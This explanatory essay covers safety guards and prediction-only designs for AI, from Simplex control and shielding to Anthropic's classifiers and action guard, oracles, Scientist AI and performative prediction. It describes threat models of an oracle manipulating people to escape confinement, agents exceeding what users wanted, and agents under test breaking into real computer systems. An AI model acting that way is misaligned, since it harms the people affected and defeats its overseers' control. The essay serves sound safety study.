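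Lui Sha of the University of Illinois described a general design for such guards, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A capable controller that nobody can fully verify runs the machine most of the time, with a simpler, verifiable controller as a backup. Engineers work out the set of situations from which the backup can always recover, and a switching rule gives it control before the machine can leave that set. One of Sha's examples was the Boeing 777, whose main flight-control software had a backup based on the older, simpler control laws of the 747.

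The balancing pole described earlier shows how to work out a switching rule. With the same cart and motor, whether the pole can be saved depends on its angle θ and its speed θ′ together, through the quantity

z = θ + θ′/3.13

where 3.13 is the square root of 9.8, the strength of gravity. If z is between −11.7 and +11.7 degrees, a full push towards the side given by the sign of z will bring the pole back. Outside that range, no push is strong enough. This ignores the length of the track.

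The guard has to act before z reaches 11.7 degrees. Suppose it checks every 20 milliseconds and the motor takes another 20 to respond. Because the capable controller might push the wrong way at full force during those 40 milliseconds, the simple controller has to take over once z passes 8.9 degrees in either direction. If the pole leans 5 degrees and is falling at 10 degrees per second, z is 8.2 and the capable controller keeps control. At 15 degrees per second, z is 9.8 and the simple controller takes over.

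Engineers then need to verify only the simple controller, the switching rule and the program that applies them, so the capable controller can be a neural network of any size. But the guarantee depends on an accurate equation for the machine's motion and on correct measurements reaching the guard. A guard that shares a faulty sensor with the capable controller may switch too late.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues applied a similar idea to machines that learn by trial and error. Their guard, called a shield, blocks individual actions instead of taking over completely. It can remove unsafe actions from the learner's options beforehand or replace an unsafe choice afterwards.

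One of their examples, simplified here, is a tank that must never hold more than 100 litres. Opening a valve raises the level by up to 2 litres per second, and the valve must then stay open for at least three seconds. Opening it at 96 litres breaks no rule at that moment, but the level could reach 102 before the valve can close. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 94 litres.

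Alshiekh and colleagues calculate such limits by treating the problem as a game against the environment. The resulting shield permits an action only if the learner will still be able to follow the rule, whatever the environment does. It also protects the learner during training, when it is most likely to try something dangerous. The calculation needs a model of everything that could lead to a violation, which is easier to write for a water tank than for a city street.

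### Guards for language models

Developers also put guards around language models. An input guard is a classifier that checks a request before the model answers it, an output guard checks the answer, and an action guard checks each tool call before other software carries it out. Each guard sorts what it receives as allowed or forbidden, as the switching rule sorts positions of the pole.

These guards are weaker than Simplex in two ways. Nobody has an equation for the harm a command might do, so developers train the guard on examples and measure its mistakes instead of proving that it works. The guards also have no safe fallback equivalent to braking a car. If a guard stops an agent halfway through moving a database, the database may end up in a worse state than if the agent had finished or never started.

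False alarms are a bigger problem for agents than for chatbots because an agent takes so many actions. If the guard wrongly stops a harmless action with probability f, and its mistakes are independent, then

chance of at least one false alarm in n actions = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a harmless run of 1,000 actions has a 63% chance of at least one interruption.

| False-alarm rate per action | 10 actions | 100 actions | 1,000 actions |
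|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 4% | 33% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |

To interrupt only 5% of harmless runs of this length, the guard would have to make no more than about one mistake in 20,000 actions.

Real mistakes are probably not independent, since a guard that misclassifies a command once is likely to do so again. Suppose that each run has 1,000 actions, that 2% of runs use a certain harmless command 50 times each, and that the guard always blocks this command but makes no other mistakes. The average false-alarm rate is still 0.1%, but only 2% of runs are interrupted, though those runs may be impossible to finish. Developers therefore need to measure how many runs a guard disrupts as well as its error rate per action.

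Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that input and output guards increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% for a newer version. These rates apply to chatbot traffic, so they can't be used directly as rates per action.

The newer version also reads each answer together with the request, because the meaning of an answer can depend on the question. To save computation, one classifier screens everything, and a second, more computationally demanding one examines only what looks suspicious. If the second check takes 50 times as much computation as the first and 5% of the traffic needs it, the average is 1 + 0.05 × 50 = 3.5 units, compared with 50 for using the second check every time. Anthropic reports that its complete system used 40 times less computation than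 a single large classifier that read every exchange.

*Claude Code auto mode* (2026), also from Anthropic, describes an action guard for a programming agent. The company had found that users approved 93% of the agent's permission requests. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, but someone who approves nearly everything may stop reading carefully, much as the operator in Tempe stopped watching the road. The guard's first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. A second stage then checked the flagged actions, which lowered the rate to 0.4%.

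At that rate, almost every run with 1,000 checked actions would have a false alarm. Anthropic makes each alarm less disruptive. A blocked agent receives the reason and can try another approach, and the software calls in a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. A run of 1,000 harmless actions would produce about four false alarms, and if they were independent, three in a row would almost never happen. But an agent that needs a command the guard always wrongly blocks could reach three in a row very quickly.

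If harmful actions are rare, most of the guard's alarms will still be false, like those of the pedestrian detector. A developer can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before blocking an action, but the guard will then miss more harmful actions. Anthropic's guard missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted. Uber faced the same trade-off when it delayed emergency braking by a second to avoid false alarms.

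## Is a system that only predicts safer than one that acts?

A guard lets a machine act and is meant to catch the harmful actions. Some researchers have proposed a more drastic precaution for very capable AI. They would build systems that answer questions and leave every action to people. The best-known versions are tool AI, oracles and Scientist AI.

### Tools, oracles and scientists

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, criticised the institute, a research group on AI risk, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. He was then co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, but the driver can ignore it.

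Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes Karnofsky's definition of tools and agents. Both first calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given the data. A tool then displays the calculation in a form that a person can use, while an agent takes the action. Karnofsky argued that programmers can separate the two steps in most software, and that nothing would lead a program built to display its results to deceive anyone.

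An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) shows one reason with a deliberately pessimistic model, in which an extremely intelligent oracle earns the highest possible reward for escaping confinement. If any possible answer would lead people to release it, the oracle gives that answer. Limiting an AI to answering questions therefore doesn't make it safe if it has an incentive to use its answers for something else.

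Scientist AI tries to remove that reason. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a system with two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses all of them to estimate the probability of an answer. Each theory has a weight proportional to

2^(−length of the theory in bits) × the probability of the data if the theory is true

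so ten extra bits divide a theory's weight by 1,024. Suppose one theory has a weight of 0.8 and puts the chance that a proposed action will cause serious harm at 1%, while a rival with a weight of 0.2 puts it at 50%. The system's estimate is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 11%. A machine that kept only the leading theory would have answered 1%.

Bengio and colleagues argue that an agent needs intelligence, a range of possible actions, and goals to be dangerous. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, is designed to have no goals and can only output probabilities. It also keeps no memory between questions, so it can't pursue a plan across them.

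Bengio and colleagues give an exact example of what they mean by a goal. A classifier trained with the logarithmic loss has no goal, because nothing in its training favours one outcome over another. If 30% of the stones it sees are diamonds and it can't tell which, it does best by giving each stone a 0.3 probability of being a diamond. If its designer counts errors on diamonds twice, it does best with 0.6/(0.6 + 0.7), or about 0.46, and Bengio and colleagues would call that a preference. The preference is very mild, since the classifier still has no plan for producing diamonds.

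| Proposal | Output | What training may reward | Memory between questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | Possible actions and their scores | Left open | Left open |
| Oracle | Answers | Left open, and possibly the effects of the answers | Left open |
| Scientist AI | Probabilities | Only the fit to a fixed set of data | None |

Tool AI and oracles prevent a system's outputs from directly affecting its later inputs, but the outputs can still affect them through the people who read the answers. Scientist AI also changes the source of the feedback, using recorded data instead of the results of the system's own outputs.

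### LawZero's argument

Yoshua Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop this design. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains more precisely how to train the predictor and why it should be safe.

An ordinary language model learns to continue text in which people flatter, argue and protect themselves, and it may pick up those habits. The LawZero design therefore rewrites its sources before training. For example, "The bridge is safe" in a mayor's speech might become "The mayor said on 3 May that the bridge is safe", which is true whether or not the bridge is safe. The system treats the bridge's safety as unknown and estimates its probability from all the evidence, including other possible reasons for the mayor's statement. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of running programs count as facts.

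The design also requires "consequence-invariant" training, in which the consequences of using a prediction may not reward or punish the predictor. If a forecast moves a market, engineers may add the result to the data for a later version, but they may not use it to adjust the present version or choose between candidates for release. The finished predictor can still forecast consequences, and a separate program uses those forecasts to withhold answers that are too likely to cause harm.

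No real training run produces a perfect predictor, so the paper asks how likely training is to end with a dangerous one. Its central result is

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If all possible predictors are sorted, before training, into bands by how badly they fit the data, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band. C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The inequality follows almost directly from these definitions, so the argument depends on the reasons for expecting R and C to be small. The paper does not measure either quantity.

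R should be small because a catastrophe would need many wrong estimates that fit together. Suppose an attack needs 20 approvals, and a predictor with no hidden aim wrongly approves each step with probability 0.01. If the errors are independent, the chance that it approves all 20 is 10⁻⁴⁰. C should be small because training does not reward the predictor for helping the attack.

But errors with a common cause aren't independent. If the data contain no trace of a certain kind of attack, all 20 estimates may be too low. The proof doesn't cover this case, because it compares the predictor with the best estimate possible from the data, which may itself be wrong. It also doesn't cover deliberate misuse or agents that someone builds on top of the predictor. The paper specifies what the rewriting of sources must achieve but doesn't give a finished algorithm for it.

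### When a prediction changes the outcome

Karnofsky's own example, Google Maps, shows how hard it is to separate predicting from acting. It doesn't drive, but as Gwern points out, so many drivers follow its routes that they change the traffic it has to predict.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that customers may also change their finances to suit the model until the model no longer works.

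The usual formula for a classifier's error assumes a fixed population D. Perdomo and colleagues replace D with D(θ), the population that results from using a model with adjustable numbers θ. A model is stable if no other model has a lower average loss on the population that results from using the first, so retraining on that population would leave it unchanged. A model is optimal if it has the lowest average loss when each model is tested on the population that would result from using it.

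Their illustration is a biased coin, but the same arithmetic applies to a school that publishes each pupil's predicted chance of passing an exam. Suppose half the pupils are in group A and half in group B, and without published predictions 70% of A and 30% of B would pass. A prediction above 50% encourages pupils and raises their pass rate, while one below 50% discourages them and lowers it, in each case by a fifth of the prediction's distance from 50%.

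A model trained on past results publishes a predicted pass rate of 70% for group A. The encouragement adds 4 percentage points, so 74% pass. After retraining, the model publishes 74%, and 74.8% pass. Further retraining leads to a stable model, which publishes 75% for group A, and 75% pass. Its prediction for group B settles at 25% in the same way.

| Model | Prediction for A | A's actual pass rate | Prediction for B | B's actual pass rate | Average squared error |
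|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 25% | 25% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 16.7% | 23.3% | 0.183 |

The optimal model is wrong about both pass rates but has the lower error, because its exaggerated predictions push pupils towards more predictable results. If engineers trained a predictor on the accuracy of its forecasts after publication, they would reward this kind of exaggeration. Perdomo and colleagues note that any problem in which predictions influence outcomes can also be written as reinforcement learning.

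LawZero's training rule forbids that reward. But repeated retraining on the latest results is enough to produce the stable model, which lowers group B's pass rate from 30% to 25% without any such reward. The LawZero design therefore has the predictor estimate the effects of publishing each possible answer.

Some questions have more than one answer that would come true if given. If depositors trust a forecast that their bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure, whereas a forecast that it will survive may keep it open. In the LawZero design, a separate program chooses between such answers by explicit rules that people can inspect. This is better than leaving the choice to a network, but the program is still making a choice that may decide whether the bank fails.

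### Accurate predictions that harm patients

A predictor can also do harm without any change to its training. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical hospital that wants to spare some patients with end-stage cancer the side effects of radiotherapy. The hospital predicts each patient's chance of surviving six months and treats only those with good prospects, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws the treatment from the patients who would have benefited most.

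Invented figures for two groups of equal size show why a common test misses the harm:

| | Survival, slow tumours | Survival, fast tumours | Average survival | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, with everyone treated | 70% | 50% | 60% | 0.60 |
| After, with only slow tumours treated | 70% | 30% | 50% | 0.70 |

The AUC, a standard measure of discrimination, is the probability that the model predicts a higher chance of survival for a randomly chosen survivor than for a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. It rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because the survival rates of the two groups moved further apart. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would think the model had improved, even though one patient in ten was dying because of its use.

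A calibration check would reveal a change, because the model's prediction of 50% for fast-growing tumours no longer matches the 30% who survive. But the model would also fail the check if it had led to better treatment and more patients had survived than it predicted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is calibrated both before and after its introduction is useless for choosing treatments, because either nobody's treatment changed or the changes made no difference.

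Their proofs cover a simple case in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and the model uses one feature with two values. They tested the results in simulations, without patient data. They recommend, as the best check, a trial that gives the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how such harm can persist, using the example of ECMO, a treatment in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body. A hospital might deny ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If the machines later improve enough to save these patients, the hospital won't find out because it isn't giving them ECMO, just as a bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

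### Answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a way to stop an oracle from gaining anything by influencing people. Their counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. With some small probability, the system hides the answer, waits for the real outcome and scores the oracle automatically. In all other cases, it shuts the oracle down without a reward before anyone sees the answer. If o is the answer and F the outcome, then

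reward = −(F − o)² if the answer stays hidden, and 0 if people read it

The oracle can't predict which answers will stay hidden. Its best answer is therefore the average outcome expected if nobody reads the answer, and it gains nothing by giving an answer that would persuade someone to release it.

In an experiment, a small network learned to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, the company made a fixed profit. If people saw it, the company made 70% of that profit plus 60% of the prediction. For a company that would otherwise make 6, the trained network should predict 6, but investors and customers who see this prediction will raise the profit to 7.8. Only a prediction of 10.5 would come true if published. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones, because it had learned to predict the profits companies make when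 nobody sees the prediction.

Training is also slow, since the system gets feedback only on hidden answers. If it hides one answer in 100, it needs about 100,000 questions to produce 1,000 training examples. The questions must also have outcomes that a computer can check. For the system to learn whether a new medical treatment works, doctors must try the treatment even when they haven't seen the system's answer.

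A counterfactual oracle would have no incentive to mislead the cancer hospital, but it wouldn't help the patients either. If nobody read the prediction, the hospital would continue to treat everyone, so the oracle would predict 50% survival for fast-growing tumours, as the harmful model did. The doctors needed two predictions for each patient, one with radiotherapy and one without.

### Users who want an agent

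Even a predictor with no goals becomes part of an agent when a user connects it to a loop, as programmers do when they give a language model tools. Bengio and colleagues concede this in their 2025 paper. A simple program could repeatedly ask Scientist AI what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carry out the answer and include the result in the next question. The program would supply the goal and memory that the designers left out.

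Gwern, who published the first version of his essay in 2016, argues that users will want to do this. One of his reasons is speed. If a person takes up a share h of the time that each decision needs, then even an infinitely fast machine can speed up the process by a factor of at most

1/h

If a person's work takes up half the time of a task, a faster machine can at most double the overall speed. As the machine gets faster, the person's share of the time grows, and so does the pressure to remove them. The person may also stop being useful. In advanced chess, where people play with the help of computers, human players at first chose most of the moves. Gwern says that by about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

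His other reason is that a machine can learn more efficiently if it chooses what to observe. Suppose a machine is looking for a break in a cable with 1,024 sections, and each test shows which side of a given point the break is on. If it chooses each test after seeing the last result, it can halve the range every time and find the break in ten tests. Ten tests at points fixed in advance can't guarantee a range smaller than about 93 sections.

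A planning tool might recommend that its user turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* considers a user who asks a tool for the best plan that uses only the resources they have. One of those resources is the tool itself, so the best plan may be to let it act.

Gwern adds that an agent can do at least as well as any tool because it can always choose not to act. This argument is about ability, and a more capable machine can also do more damage. He accepts that laws and fear of disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

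Bengio and colleagues reply that Scientist AI could also guard an agent. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor would estimate the likely consequences, while other parts of the system ran independent checks and controlled what the agent could do. But Bengio and colleagues say the guard must be at least as capable as the agent, and that laws and treaties are needed too.

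They also think science can advance without agents. Scientist AI would suggest the experiments most likely to distinguish between its theories, people would run them, and the results would be added to its data. This would let it choose its observations, which answers part of Gwern's case. But the whole arrangement is a controller by Powell's standard, because each suggestion affects what the system learns next. Its safety depends on whether the people running the experiments are willing and able to refuse a bad one.

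### When people follow the score

A person who reads every prediction may still have little influence over the result. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered such a case in *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sends this score to banks, which decide whether to lend. The applicant had been unable to get a loan and wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score.

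Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. SCHUFA argued that the banks made the decisions, but the Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports that the Court relied on a finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

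The Court also wanted to close a gap in the law. Matheson's *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR* explains that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the agency wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank usually couldn't. The ruling didn't ban credit scores. According to the law firm Michalsons, the Court sent the case back to the German court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a national exemption applied. In February 2025, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court held that people can demand an understandable explanation of how an automated decision used their data, and that a complex formula isn't enough.

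The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, also covers systems that only predict. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" that can influence physical or virtual environments. A credit score and an automatic refusal therefore both count as outputs under this definition. The Act sets duties largely according to how a system is used, and it lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. Under the SCHUFA ruling, by contrast, whether a score counts as a decision depends on how closely lenders follow it, so the same calculation could be a decision at one bank and only advice at another.

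One reply is that an advisory system can make disagreement easier. Karnofsky wanted a tool to show alternatives and its reasons for ranking them, and Scientist AI would provide explanations that a user could question in increasing detail. These explanations help only if users read them, and Gwern expects people to check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it. This may have happened with the users who approved nearly every request from Anthropic's programming agent. A bank could measure this reliance by counting how often its staff depart from the score. If they refuse 980 of 1,000 applicants with low scores, the score has in effect decided nearly all of those cases.

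### Training or access?

In 2026, AI agents under test broke into real organisations' computer systems, which they could do only because they were able to run commands. Without that ability, a system can't cause this kind of harm, whatever aims it may have. Engineers can also check a system for a network connection far more easily than they can check a large neural network for hidden goals.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, relies only on limiting the oracle's output. The oracle must choose from a list of answers that its designers consider safe. A 5-bit limit allows 32 answers. The limit is hard to maintain if users want more information. They could have two oracles each supply half of a longer answer, but the halves can combine in 1,024 ways, some of which may be unsafe.

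Training matters most where limits on access are weak. Rewarding an oracle for the effects of its answers creates an incentive to manipulate the people who read them, which training only to fit recorded data avoids. A predictor without goals would also be a more trustworthy guard for an agent. But the case for making systems safer through training is still mostly theoretical. LawZero's bound depends on two numbers that no one has measured, whereas the benefit of removing a machine's ability to run commands doesn't depend on any theory of what it has learned.

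The two precautions work best together, but they don't prevent every harm. The hospital's survival model had no goal and no power to prescribe treatment, yet it shortened patients' lives. The hospital could have discovered this only by testing the model and its doctors together, as a controller, and comparing how long patients lived with and without the model.
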